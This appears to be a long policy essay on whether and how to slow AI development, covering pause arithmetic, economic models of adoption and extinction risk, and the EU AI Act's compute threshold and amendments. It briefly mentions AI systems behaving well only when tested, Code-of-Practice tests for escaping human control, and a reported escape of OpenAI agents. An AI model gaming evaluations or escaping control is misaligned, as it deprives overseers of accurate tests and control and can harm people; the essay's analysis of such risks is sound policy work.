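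Some supporters of the letter would reply that it also asked for new regulators, audits and liability rules, which governments could have worked on without better models to study. That is true, but governments could also do this work without a pause, and six months is a short time for legislation. Another possible defence is that a pause in 2023 would have made today's models six months less advanced, but this assumes that progress would have resumed at its old rate. Chips would have kept improving during the pause, so the laboratories might have caught up quickly.

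In *Signing the Statement on Superintelligence*, a couple who fund AI research explain that they held off on earlier appeals because they hoped laboratories would make more progress on safety. They signed this statement because capabilities had moved "way beyond what anyone is prepared for" and they wanted to buy time for safety research.

### When a year's wait pays

Amodei's question about the extra time can be made exact with an example. A new technology brings benefits of 10 a year for ten years if it is safe, and an irreversible loss of 100 if it is not. If the chance of harm is p, adopting it at once is worth

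100(1 − p) − 100p

on average. Now suppose that waiting a year reveals whether it is safe. The government then adopts it only if it is, and gets nine years of benefits instead of ten, which is worth 90(1 − p) on average. Waiting is better when

100p > 10(1 − p)

or when p is above 1/11, about 9%.

Adopting the technology immediately is better than never adopting it as long as p is below 50%. When p is between 9% and 50%, a government should wait if it can, and adopt now if its only alternative is never adopting. At 20%, adopting now is worth 60 and waiting is worth 72, so the option value of not committing yet is 12.

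Most of this value disappears if the year is unlikely to settle the question:

| Chance that a year's wait reveals whether it is safe | Waiting pays once the chance of harm exceeds |
|---|---|
| 100% | 9% |
| 50% | 17% |
| 20% | 33% |

If the harm can be discovered only by using AI, a government learns nothing about it by waiting. At a 20% chance of harm, a government that waits a year and then adopts anyway gets 52 instead of 60, because it faces the same danger a year later and has lost a year of benefits.

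One of two ways around this is a small trial. If 5% of people use the technology for a year, and the harm is also 5% as large, the government learns what it needs to know for a possible loss of 5. At a 20% chance of harm, the trial is worth 71.4, almost as much as waiting would be if it revealed everything. This works only if the harm is proportional to the size of the trial, as it is for a medicine with side effects but not for a virus that escapes from a single laboratory.

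A pause can also give engineers time to make the technology safer. Suppose waiting reveals nothing about whether the technology is harmful, but engineers halve the chance that it is. Waiting is then worthwhile if the initial chance exceeds about 9.5%, so halving the danger is nearly as good as learning everything about it. Amodei's case for slowing down rests mainly on this benefit. It requires less confidence that AI is dangerous than that a year of safety research would make much difference.

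### Models of how fast to adopt

Economists have built this reasoning into formal models, and they disagree largely because they make different assumptions about how people learn.

Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman (2024) assume that society learns over time whether a new technology is harmful, regardless of how much it is used. Businesses in many sectors can become more productive by switching to it, but it may later turn out to be harmful, and some of those that have switched won't be able to switch back. The best policy is to adopt it slowly at first and then faster, because each year without bad news makes everyone more confident that the technology is safe. If the possible damage grows in proportion to the productivity gains, a technology that improves faster should spread more slowly, which is the opposite of what businesses would choose. Businesses also adopt it too fast because they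 bear only part of the damage. A single tax on all of them helps, but it usually can't produce the best outcome because the right pace differs between sectors.

The weak point in the case for slowing AI is its assumption about how people learn of harms. Joshua Gans (2025) instead assumes that people discover harms only by using AI, which generally reverses the advice. Slow adoption then delays the discovery of harms as well as the benefits, so a government should often want AI to spread faster, especially where it can reverse the adoption later. This reasoning fits chatbots that give bad legal advice, because ordinary use reveals the mistakes and a firm can turn the chatbot off. But if a harm is irreversible, discovering it through use comes too late. Gans's result therefore supports releasing ordinary products more strongly than training the most capable systems.

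João Guerreiro, Sergio Rebelo and Pedro Teles (2023), whose earlier model concerned robot taxes, study how to make developers take account of harm to others. In their model, nobody knows an algorithm's side effects before people use it, but a developer can test it first. They find that neither requiring approval nor requiring tests is enough on its own. When tests are cheap, combining compulsory testing with liability for harm comes close to the ideal, even if a developer cannot pay for all the damage it causes. AI developers fit that description well, given what Anthropic told investors about insurance. But the combination relies on tests that find the serious harms, and a harmful AI system would pass if it could tell that it was being tested and behaved well.

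All three models assume that the government knows how learning works. *Robust Technology Regulation* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2024) drops this assumption. In its model, a company develops a technology and learns privately about its dangers, and the regulator doesn't know what the company will learn, how quickly, or whether it will learn anything. Koh and Sanguanmoo find that a simple rule does best in the worst case. The company pays a fixed fee, then experiments without further tax up to a limit, where it must stop.

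The company always wants to go further than society would, because it keeps more of the gains or suffers less of the harm. If news is bad enough to make the company stop, society would want it to stop too, so below the limit the regulator should do nothing that might weaken the company's reaction to bad news. The limit protects against what they call weak optimism. Each year without bad news makes the company slightly more confident, as in the calculation about GPT-4, and it keeps going on evidence that would not satisfy anyone who had to bear the full harm. A tax that rises steadily with development doesn't prevent this, so the worst-case losses can be unlimited. They think this pattern is natural for rare and extreme harms, such as an engineered pandemic.

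A fixed limit would eventually hold back a safe technology, so Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, also consider a limit that changes as the regulator learns. When they combine the two kinds of learning, from scaling up a technology and from letting time pass, the rule that does best in the worst case is an adaptive speed limit, which caps how much the technology may grow in each period. The regulator works out how fast it would expand the technology if it were in control, using only what it knows, and forbids the company to go faster. If the company goes more slowly, it has probably learnt something worrying, and society benefits from its caution.

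The speed limit also avoids a problem of commitment. Many rules look good when a government announces them, but it is later tempted to change them, and companies that foresee this act accordingly. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that, among the rules with the best worst-case guarantee, the adaptive speed limit is the only one the regulator would never later want to replace. It is therefore the only one of them that works without a binding promise. Koh and Sanguanmoo also extend the result to the case where time allows people to make the technology safer, as Amodei hopes.

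This is probably the best theoretical argument for slowing AI without stopping it, and it doesn't depend on a forecast of what companies will discover. But to calculate the path that sets the limit, the regulator still needs a probability that the technology is harmful and an estimate of both the gains and the losses. She must also be able to measure the technology's level, which is difficult because better training methods can make an AI system more capable without any visible increase in size. The theoretical model includes only one company and no foreign rivals. It also assumes that the company is too eager, whereas some companies are too timid because most of the benefits of their work go to other people, and a speed limit can't make them go faster. Finally, a policy with the best worst-case outcome can have poor results on average.

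### How much extinction risk growth is worth

None of these models quantifies the loss from human extinction. Charles Jones (2024), an economist at Stanford, does so in a deliberately simple model where AI raises everyone's consumption by 10% a year but brings a 1% chance of extinction each year. He asks how long society should run AI before switching it off for good.

One more year of AI adds 10% to consumption and costs a 1% chance of losing everything. If people value a year of life at ten times what they consume in a year, the two are equal, because 1% of 10 is the same as 10% of 1. In symbols, with growth g, yearly risk δ and v for the value of a year of life divided by yearly consumption, society should stop when

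v = g/δ

Jones sets v at about six today, so starting is worthwhile. But v rises as people get richer, because they have more to lose and gain less from further consumption. How fast it rises depends on γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to welfare. If γ is 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before, and if γ is 3, a quarter as much.

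| γ | Years of AI before stopping | Consumption by then | Total chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 times today's | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.6 times today's | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.3 times today's | 2% |

People who agree on every fact about AI could therefore disagree about whether to run it for two years or forty. Many economists think γ is nearer 2 than 1, which favours stopping early. The risk matters just as much. If it were 2% a year instead of 1%, g/δ would be 5, below today's value of 6, and society should not start at all, whatever γ is.

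Longer lives raise the extinction risk people would accept by more than higher consumption does. Suppose people discount the future by 1% a year and have a 1% chance of dying each year, and AI halves that chance. The rest of their lives becomes worth a third more (1/0.015 against 1/0.02), so they would break even if AI also carried a 25% chance of losing everything. Jones finds that people would accept extinction risks of about this size even if γ is 2 or 3, because an extra year of life doesn't lose its value the way an extra car does.

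Jones treats the risk as known, so nobody in his model gains anything by waiting to learn more. The simple version also leaves out what other countries would do after one of them stopped developing AI, and it gives no weight to people who would never be born. Counting them would make extinction much worse.

### Whether a small chance of extinction justifies a halt

Many supporters of a halt think extinction is so bad that even a small chance of it justifies one. The break-even rule can test this. If each life is valued at $1 million, well below the figure American agencies use, the deaths of eight billion people would cost $8,000 trillion. Suppose a one-year worldwide halt costs $5 trillion in lost output, roughly 4% of the world total, and removes a tenth of the extinction risk. The halt is then worthwhile if the chance of extinction is above 5/(0.1 × 8,000), or about 0.6%.

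These numbers are invented, but they show that the argument is serious even at fairly ordinary odds. People tend to leave out the tenth, the share of the danger that a pause would remove. A pause that delays the same training run by a year, with nothing learnt or repaired in the meantime, removes almost none of the danger, so even a high chance of extinction would not justify it.

Critics first object that the halt would also lead to deaths. Amodei thinks AI could cure most major diseases in five to ten years, and about 60 million people die every year. If a year's delay caused 10 million deaths that would otherwise have been avoided, then at the same value per life it would add $10 trillion to the cost of the halt and raise the break-even probability from 0.6% to 1.9%.

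Supporters of a halt can accept this and still argue that the comparison favours them, because a late cure still saves everyone who falls ill afterwards, whereas extinction is permanent. They can add that neither the 2023 letter nor the 2025 statement would stop people using existing AI in medicine. This reply is reasonable, but nobody knows how much of the medical benefit depends on stronger systems than today's. It also gets weaker as the halt gets longer. Researchers might fix the most obvious problems in the first year, but the tenth year would do at least as much harm as the first and might achieve very little.

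AI might also prevent catastrophes unrelated to AI, for example by helping to develop vaccines in time to stop a pandemic. Leopold Aschenbrenner and Philip Trammell argue that faster growth can make humanity safer overall, because richer societies spend more on safety and pass through the dangerous period sooner. If other dangers carry a 0.1% chance of extinction a year and advanced AI would halve it, each year's delay adds 0.05 percentage points of risk, equivalent to a loss of about $4 trillion. This raises the break-even probability again, to 2.4%.

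But AI also makes some of those other catastrophes more likely. Bioweapons are among the main worries of the groups suing the AI companies, and a model that can design a vaccine may know enough to help someone design a virus. Unless AI helps defenders much more than attackers, the $4 trillion figure is too high and could even have the wrong sign. Researchers can investigate whether it does by testing particular capabilities of existing models.

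### Rivals who would carry on

The objection from rivalry is more damaging because it lowers the share of the danger that a halt would remove. If the United States stopped and other countries did not, they would eventually build the same systems, perhaps with less care. If this cut the share from a tenth to a fiftieth, the break-even probability, with the other costs included, would rise from 2.4% to about 12%. If the rival were careless enough, a halt would even increase the danger. Amodei rejects a full stop partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build advanced AI first.

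This objection is strongest against the lawsuit, because a California court can bind five groups of American companies but not a laboratory in China. The plaintiffs would reply that no other industry may keep selling an unsafe product on the grounds that someone else would sell it instead. That seems right as a point about legal responsibility, but it doesn't show that an order against these companies would make anyone safer.

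The 2023 letter asked all key actors to pause, and its supporters have a better answer, which is that a country gains nothing by being the first to build a system it can't control. Suppose that two countries have agreed to pause, that breaking the agreement would gain either of them 50, and that a disaster would cost it 1,000. Each will keep the agreement if it believes that breaking it would add more than five percentage points to the chance of disaster. So the agreement can hold even between governments that distrust each other, but it will fail if either thinks the added risk is only two percentage points. An international halt therefore needs more confidence than a national one, and at least two governments must share that confidence.

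Two governments that both fear AI can still race to build it. Once one country is building dangerous systems, a second adds less to the danger by joining in, and by staying out it leaves the other with all the power. Each then races because the other does, although both would prefer a pause. To pause, each needs a way to check that the other has stopped, which the 2023 letter left unspecified. Supporters of a halt often cite nuclear weapons, where inspectors have helped keep the number of armed states low. Large data centres are conspicuous, as uranium plants are, but software is easier to copy than plutonium is to produce, and better methods keep reducing the computation a given capability needs. Verification would probably be harder than it was for nuclear weapons and might work for only a few years at a time.

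The White House and China made a little progress in September 2026 by agreeing to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, a step Amodei applauds. Governments that hear about each other's accidents may come to agree on how large the danger is, though a hotline does not limit anyone's research.

Rivalry between companies in the same country is easier to deal with, because one government can make a rule for all of them. Without such a rule, even willing companies have trouble slowing down together. Huamani and Chan (2026), in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, list commercial competition, the pursuit of profit and opposition from President Trump among the obstacles. The companies also face a suit claiming that their agreement to coordinate a slowdown broke antitrust law, according to CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*. Several of them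 are defending a separate case because they haven't stopped.

### Tiny probabilities

The last objection is that an argument of this form can justify anything. If extinction is infinitely bad, even a one-in-a-trillion chance of it outweighs any ordinary harm, and people can invent such a chance for almost any activity. They can also invent one for halting AI, which might lead to a war over suspected cheating or leave humanity without the AI it needed to survive some other threat. When both policies risk an infinite loss, comparing their expected losses can't show which is better.

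People who want a halt mostly reply that the chance of catastrophe isn't tiny. Koh and Sanguanmoo cite survey evidence that about half of leading AI researchers put the risk of extremely bad outcomes, such as human extinction, at 10% or more. At 10%, the case for a halt doesn't depend on assuming an infinite loss. But Koh and Sanguanmoo also point out that informed people disagree widely. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, the participant at the 75th percentile gave catastrophic AI risks a probability about 100 times as high as the participant at the 25th.

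Suppose these two people put the chance of extinction at 10% and 0.1%. For a worldwide halt that people use well, the break-even probability was 2.4% after counting lost lives and other catastrophes, so the first person should support it and the second should oppose it. For a halt by one country, the break-even probability was about 12%, so neither should support it. On these figures, a small chance of extinction can justify a coordinated halt, at least to someone who takes the higher estimates seriously, but not a halt by one country.

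Some philosophers would choose the policy whose worst outcome is least bad, without relying on probabilities. Stephen Gardiner (2006), drawing on John Rawls, argues that this is reasonable only when the worst outcome is unacceptable, nobody can give reliable probabilities, and people would lose little they care about by choosing the cautious policy. AI may well meet the first two conditions. It meets the third only for people who care little about what stronger systems could offer beyond today's, and someone with a disease that current medicine can't treat is unlikely to be one of them.

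## The EU AI Act: fixed rules for a changing technology

While campaigners were asking for a pause in 2023, European legislators were negotiating the AI Act, which would let companies keep building AI under detailed rules. The European Commission proposed the Act in April 2021, and its last provisions will not apply until August 2028, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025). AI has changed a great deal since the proposal, so the Act's history gives some idea of how well legislators can write detailed rules in advance.

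### A draft that sorted AI by its use

The 2021 draft regulated AI as a product with an intended purpose, much as EU law regulates lifts and toys. It banned a few uses, such as social scoring by governments, and classed others as high-risk, including hiring, exam marking, credit scoring and border control. Companies selling systems for high-risk uses had to test and document the systems and allow for human oversight. Any company whose system talked to people had to tell them it was a machine. The draft added no new duties for most other AI.

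A general-purpose chatbot doesn't fit this scheme, because it has no single intended purpose. The same model can write a poem, rank job applicants and explain a medical scan. Its maker could truthfully say it intended no high-risk use. A small company that then used the model to rank applicants would have had to meet the high-risk rules, even though it couldn't inspect the training data or change how the model worked. If legislators had treated every possible use as intended, the strictest rules would have applied to a tool that most people used for emails.

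OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Six days later, national governments agreed on their version of the law, according to the Council of the EU's *Timeline*. Their version addressed general-purpose systems but left the Commission to decide later how the high-risk rules should apply to them. In June 2023, Parliament proposed specific duties for the makers of the large models behind chatbots. That November, France, Germany and Italy tried to replace these duties with self-regulation, partly to protect European start-ups. After three days of talks in December, negotiators settled on light duties for all general-purpose models and heavier ones for models that pose "systemic risk", meaning a risk of serious harm on a European scale. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024.

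The law kept its rules on uses, and they still suit the technology fairly well. Unfair hiring does the same harm whether the employer uses a chatbot or a simple formula, so lawmakers can write a rule about hiring without forecasting the technology. But the drafters wrongly assumed that each product would have one use.

### Why the law counts operations

The heavier duties apply to models whose abilities match or exceed those of the most advanced ones. Nobody can fully establish a model's abilities before people have used it, so the law presumes that a model has such abilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, which are single additions or multiplications (European Commission's *Article 51*). The preamble calls this number only "one of the relevant approximations" for ability (European Commission's *Recital 111*).

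Training computation has some practical advantages as a stand-in for danger. A company knows roughly how much it will use before training starts, because it has to reserve the chips. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) add that computation combines a model's size and the amount of training data in one figure that is fairly easy to estimate. The threshold also spared small developers. In 2024, reaching it cost tens of millions of euros, according to the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024).

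The usual estimate is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in its training. For each token, every parameter takes part in about two operations when the model makes a prediction and about four more when training corrects it. For the largest version of Meta's Llama 3.1, this gives 6 × 405 billion × 15 trillion, or about 3.6 × 10^25.

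| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Operations | Threshold of 10^25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small model in the Commission's guidelines | 3.8 billion | 3.3 trillion | 7.5 × 10^22 | Far below |
| Llama 3.1, medium version | 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10^24 | Below |
| Llama 3.1, largest version | 405 billion | 15 trillion | 3.6 × 10^25 | Above |

Once a company knows that a model will pass the threshold, it has two weeks to notify the Commission. It must then test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, reduce any serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The Commission's *General FAQ* says the company may argue that its model is less capable than crossing the threshold implies. The Commission may also designate a model below the threshold. These exceptions exist because the threshold is a crude measure, but *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining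 Frontier* (2025) expects it to matter more than the word "presumption" implies, because it provides an actual cutoff.

### Where computation and danger come apart

Any measurable stand-in for danger will catch some harmless models and miss some dangerous ones. In December 2024 Meta released Llama 3.3, a 70-billion-parameter model that it said performed about as well as its 405-billion-parameter one. Training Llama 3.3 had taken roughly a sixth of the computation. If Meta was right, two models with similar abilities fell on opposite sides of the threshold.

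The threshold also excludes computation used after training. Since late 2024, companies have sold models that reason at length before they answer, or try several answers and choose the best. *Beyond Training* (2026) suggests that an ability requiring 10^26 training operations in a model that answers at once might require only 10^24 in one that computes for longer. The first model would be at ten times the threshold and the second at a tenth of it. No existing threshold law attaches duties to this extra computation. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) argues that it could make the whole threshold approach fail, but notes that many of the techniques stop helping after a point. Counting the extra computation would be difficult because customers can decide how long a model works on each question.

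A small model can also learn from a large one. If a model with a trillion parameters writes a trillion tokens of worked answers, at about two operations per parameter per token, it uses 2 × 10^24 operations. Training a 30-billion-parameter model on these answers and ten trillion other tokens takes about the same amount, for a total of about 4 × 10^24, less than half the threshold. The preamble counts the computation used to generate training data but doesn't mention the computation used to train the large model, even though the quality of the answers depends on that training.

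Some models may be dangerous because of their subject, even if they took less computation to train than the 10^25 operations above which the Act presumes systemic risk. ESM3, a biology model that designs proteins, took about 10^24. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that the Commission could still designate it as a model with systemic risk.

Meanwhile, a growing number of ordinary models exceed the threshold. As of April 2025, about 30 public models exceeded it, and *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecasts between 103 and 306 by the end of 2028, with a median of 165. Many of these will be well behind the best models at the time.

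Whether that is a reason to raise the threshold depends on the threshold's purpose. If the aim is to single out the most advanced models, as the law's definition suggests, the threshold has to rise as models grow. If the aim is to catch every model with a particular dangerous ability, better training methods are a reason to lower it. For example, if the computation needed to reach the same ability fell by two-thirds each year, an ability that took 10^25 operations in 2023 would take about 4 × 10^23 in 2026. A model that can help someone design a virus is still dangerous when fifty others can do the same. But some duties lose their value, since there is little point in guarding a model against theft when anyone can download one just as good.

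A crude threshold may still be good enough if the duties are cheap. Suppose they cost €5 million per model and would reduce a €10 billion harm by a tenth. Imposing them on all 165 models in the median forecast would then break even if, on average, one in 200 would otherwise cause such a harm. Banning the same models would require a much better way to identify the dangerous ones.

The alternatives to a computation threshold also have problems. Test scores measure ability more directly, but they are available only after training, and a company can train a model to do well on the test. The number of users shows how far a harm could spread, but a model that crosses a user threshold is already in wide use. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) concludes that computation may be most useful as a first filter for choosing which models to examine more closely.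 That seems right, and the Act allows for it, but it will work only if officials have the time and skill to examine the models.

### Changing the threshold

The Commission can change the threshold by a delegated act, which is a rule it adopts itself under powers in the original law. Parliament and national governments have three months to object, and can extend this by another three. The threshold is therefore far easier to revise than Europe's old rules for genetically modified crops. The law requires the Commission to update the threshold when necessary, but sets no formula or deadline for doing so.

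So far the Commission has mostly discussed doing so. The news service MLex reported that in August 2025 the Commission was preparing to tell governments about its plan for an update, and that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to reduce the burden on their own companies. A review was among the Commission's priorities for 2026 (LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026)). In April, Bertuzzi (2026) reported that experts expected tens of models to cross the threshold within months and that the Commission had not committed to changing it. The consolidated text of 27 July 2026 still has the original threshold.

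The delay weakens the argument that legislators can write imperfect rules now because officials will correct them later. The Commission had the legal power to change the number, along with expert advice and pressure from two large governments. But companies had planned around the existing number, and changing it every year would make planning harder.

### The Code of Practice

The Act requires makers of the most advanced models to assess and reduce risks but gives few details of how. Independent experts set out the details in a Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. The Code's chapters on transparency and copyright apply to all general-purpose models, while its safety and security chapter applies only to the most advanced. Under that chapter, companies decide in advance which risks they will not accept. They then test whether a model could help people make biological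 weapons or attack computers, or could escape human control, and report the results to the Commission.

The Code is voluntary, but signing it is the simplest way to show compliance. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral signed. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign (PPC Land, *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*). Meta must still obey the Act and persuade the Commission by other means that it complies.

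Putting the details in a code is a sensible response to uncertainty, since experts can rewrite it without new legislation. But the Code leaves companies to decide how much risk is acceptable. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) points out that no major framework defines acceptable risk in measurable terms. A company could follow every step of the Code and still release a model that others would consider reckless.

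### The digital omnibus

The high-risk rules, the oldest part of the law, ran into trouble before they applied because the technical standards for them were late. Companies were supposed to follow these standards to meet requirements such as accuracy and human oversight. In May 2023 the Commission asked Europe's standards bodies to write them by April 2025. The bodies missed that deadline and the next one, and published the first standard only in October 2026. Without standards, companies would have had to guess what the rules meant in practice.

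In November 2025 the Commission proposed the "digital omnibus on AI", a set of amendments. The new law took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before most of the high-risk rules would have applied. According to the Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence*, it also bans AI systems that make sexual images of real people without their consent and gives companies less extra time to mark AI-generated content. As of early December 2026, the timetable is:

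| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on practices such as social scoring |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for makers of new general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission can fine these companies; chatbots must identify themselves as AI |
| 2 December 2026 | Ban on non-consensual sexual images; older systems must mark AI-generated content |
| 2 August 2027 | Models released before August 2025 must comply |
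| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for stand-alone systems, postponed by 16 months |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for AI inside products, postponed by a year |

Several groups in Parliament complained that the amendments did not simplify the law enough, while the Greens and the Left said the EU had "yielded to blackmail" by reopening it (Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules*). The United States had pressed Europe to loosen its rules, and European leaders were worried about competitiveness, so the missing standards were not the only reason for the delay.

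### What the rules cost and what they have achieved

The most detailed estimate of compliance costs predates ChatGPT. In a study for the Commission, Andrea Renda and colleagues (2021) listed the tasks each high-risk requirement would involve, estimated how many hours they would take and multiplied the hours by wages. A company that did none of these tasks already would pay about €29,000 for a system that costs €170,000 to build, or 17% of the build cost. A company without a quality-management system would also need €193,000 to €330,000 to set one up. That would be a serious expense for a start-up with a single product, but a large firm could spread it over a hundred products.

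The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank critical of the law, used the 17% to calculate that the Act would cost Europe €31 billion over five years. Researchers who had worked on the original study objected that the calculation applied the 17% to all AI spending, although only a minority of systems are high-risk and many companies already do some of the required work. If a tenth of spending went on high-risk systems, the extra cost would be at most 1.7% of total AI spending. *EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027* (Mills, 2026) attributes to the Commission an estimate of €23,850 to €40,400 per system, but gives no method. None of these figures includes the value of products that companies decide not to build.

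The best-known delays to AI products in the EU involved privacy and competition law rather than the AI Act. Google kept its chatbot Bard out of the EU until July 2023, after Ireland's privacy regulator asked for more information. In 2024 Apple held back several AI features in Europe and blamed competition law. The AI Act's duties applied to neither company at the time. European users may well wait longer for some products because of the Act, but nobody has separated its effect from those of the older laws.

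The safety benefits are just as hard to measure. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had all published their own safety frameworks before the Code existed. The law might stop companies from abandoning such commitments when competition intensifies, but that benefit would be difficult to observe.

Enforcement has barely begun. The Commission can now demand documents, examine models, order companies to reduce risks and fine them up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Its AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026 (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). The unit that evaluates models had 36 people when the powers took effect (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*).

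The escape of OpenAI's agents that July exposed another gap. The Act mostly covers models once companies put them on the market, and it generally exempts testing before release. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) summarises New York Times reporting that enforcement was therefore unclear in this case. The Commission's guidance does cover a model that a company uses internally if that use is essential to a product it sells. But legislators in 2023 were thinking mainly of harm to customers, and an unreleased model can now attack people who aren't its developer's customers.

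### Yesterday's technology or a power held ready

Critics say the law has been out of date at every stage. The draft missed general-purpose models, and the threshold added to cover them ignores computation after training. Critics also think the rules are hard to retract. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the omnibus changes "more cosmetic than real" because the heavy demands on high-risk systems remain and Brussels has only delayed them. The amendments did postpone most of those demands instead of removing them, so a company planning a product for 2028 still has to prepare for them.

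Defenders answer that legislators have corrected the text twice, once in draft after ChatGPT's release and once through the omnibus, the first formal amendment since adoption (Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026)). In The Regulatory Review's *How to Regulate, or Not Regulate, AI*, Viktor Mayer-Schönberger and Urs Gasser regard such changes as a crucial feature of regulation, though they concede that institutions tend to prefer stability to revision. The omnibus took eight months from proposal to law, against about three years for the reform on gene-edited plants. It probably moved faster because unworkable rules were due to apply on a fixed date that was approaching. Legislators will have less reason to hurry once companies have adapted to the rules, even if the rules do little good.

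Defenders also point out that the Act gave Europe legal powers before it badly needed them. When Amodei called in September 2026 for outside evaluators to examine advanced models, Constantin (2026) noted in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down* that Europe had written much of what Amodei wanted into law a year earlier. That is somewhat generous, because Amodei proposed giving evaluators the same access as employees, and the Act doesn't do that. But more than five years passed between the Commission's proposal and the power to fine a model's maker. If Europe had started only after the agents escaped, the same process would have lasted until late 2031.

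This argument supports some parts of the Act much better than others. A power to demand information or examine a model is useful under almost any forecast, and places little burden on companies until officials use it. The detailed high-risk requirements depended on standards nobody had written yet. Legislators could have waited for those standards before setting the requirements, and still kept the power to investigate.

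## Preparing first and regulating on evidence: disclosure laws, triggers and state capacity

Some proposals consist almost entirely of powers that governments hold ready. Winter and Bullock, two legal researchers, set out the fullest version in *Radical Optionality* (April 2026). They want governments to avoid heavy regulation of AI for now, and to spend very freely on becoming able to regulate it well later. Their case starts from four assumptions:

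- there is a real possibility that transformative AI will arrive within ten years;
- nobody knows what it will be able to do, what good and harm will come of it, or how best to govern it;
- a technology that powerful, with military uses, will inevitably need some government oversight;
- governments take years to build the capacity for that oversight, so they can't wait until the technology exists.

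Only the first premise is a forecast of AI's trajectory, and it concerns whether something could happen, not when. The argument depends mostly on the fourth, because a government that could hire experts and write good rules within six months would lose little by waiting for clear evidence.

Winter and Bullock think that people who want no regulation at all tacitly doubt that AI will become very powerful. Hardly anyone would let private citizens buy nuclear weapons, so someone who expects AI to matter as much in war can't consistently want a free market in it. This argument shows only that some rules will be necessary eventually. Winter and Bullock add that an unprepared government will probably write harsh or incompetent rules once it becomes alarmed, which would hurt the industry too.

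They also reject anticipatory governance, because governments have been terrible at predicting technology and their rules are hard to undo. This is a fair objection to legislators who predict a harm and regulate it in advance. It hardly applies to Guston's version, which avoids relying on a single forecast and aims to build the capacity to manage whatever comes. In that respect, his aims are much the same as theirs.

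Winter and Bullock's measures are mostly about information and people. Companies would report safety tests and security measures to the government, and publish whatever is not sensitive. A rule proposed by the Biden administration and later dropped would have required about five companies to send one email every few months. Auditors would check that companies follow their own safety plans. A bill in Congress would protect employees who report a serious danger even when nobody has broken a law. Winter and Bullock would also give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's testing body, a permanent legal basis and more money. Britain gives its equivalent roughly ten times as much as CAISI gets. They would also recruit a reserve corps of private experts for emergencies, and set security standards to stop foreign spies from stealing models.

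### Whether a 95% chance of waste is acceptable

Winter and Bullock say governments should spend almost without limit on such measures. They argue that a 5% chance of "some positive impact" on such an important invention would justify the cost a thousand times over, even with a 95% chance of wasting the money.

Suppose a testing programme costs $100 million and has a 5% chance of success. It breaks even if success is worth $2 billion. If each life is valued at $1 million, human extinction would cost $8,000 trillion, so success would only have to lower the chance of extinction by one in four million, which is a low bar. For the expected benefit to be a thousand times the cost, success would have to be worth $2 trillion, which means lowering the chance of extinction by one in 4,000. "Some positive impact" would not be enough, and it is hard to believe that a reform of government hiring would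 achieve a reduction that large.

The claim also assumes that a failed measure only wastes money, but a government database of companies' security measures could help thieves if it leaked. If a measure has a 5% chance of helping and a 5% chance of doing equal damage, its expected benefit is zero before subtracting its cost. Winter and Bullock do warn against counterproductive measures, but the chance of backfiring then matters more than the chance of wasting money. People who can test advanced AI systems well are also scarcer than money, and an argument that justifies every measure with a 5% chance of working can't help an agency decide where to assign them.

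A calculation that doesn't involve extinction also supports the proposal. In the earlier internet example, a harm costing 200 had a 15% chance of occurring, and a government could wait and respond with a late rule. Waiting costs 27.9 on average if the government has a 20% chance of responding, and 21.6 if it has an 80% chance. Capacity that raised the chance from 20% to 80% would therefore be worth 6.3. If that capacity cost 0.5, the return would be more than twelvefold, which is very good for public spending but far less than a thousandfold.

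It is less certain that expertise would make that difference. Congress failed to pass a privacy law mainly because of lobbying and party disagreement, and more engineers in government would not have solved either. If new expertise raised the chance of a response only from 20% to 25%, it would be worth about 0.53 and barely cover its cost.

### From SB 1047 to SB 53

California's first bill on the most advanced models, SB 1047, went well beyond gathering information. Passed by the legislature in August 2024, it would have required developers to hire outside auditors, keep the ability to shut a model down, and hold back any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it the next month. He objected that it singled out models by size and cost, and that a small model used in a dangerous setting could do just as much harm.

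Winter and Bullock point out that one of the California bill's definitions quickly became outdated. The bill covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Within months, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model built on another model whose final training run apparently cost less than $6 million. California would have needed a new law to change the $100 million threshold.

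Newsom asked a group of academics for advice, and they reported in June 2025. They recommended disclosure, incident reporting, whistleblower protection and outside evaluation, so that policymakers would later have better evidence. One of their examples was the tobacco industry, which had known far more about the harm from its products than it told the public.

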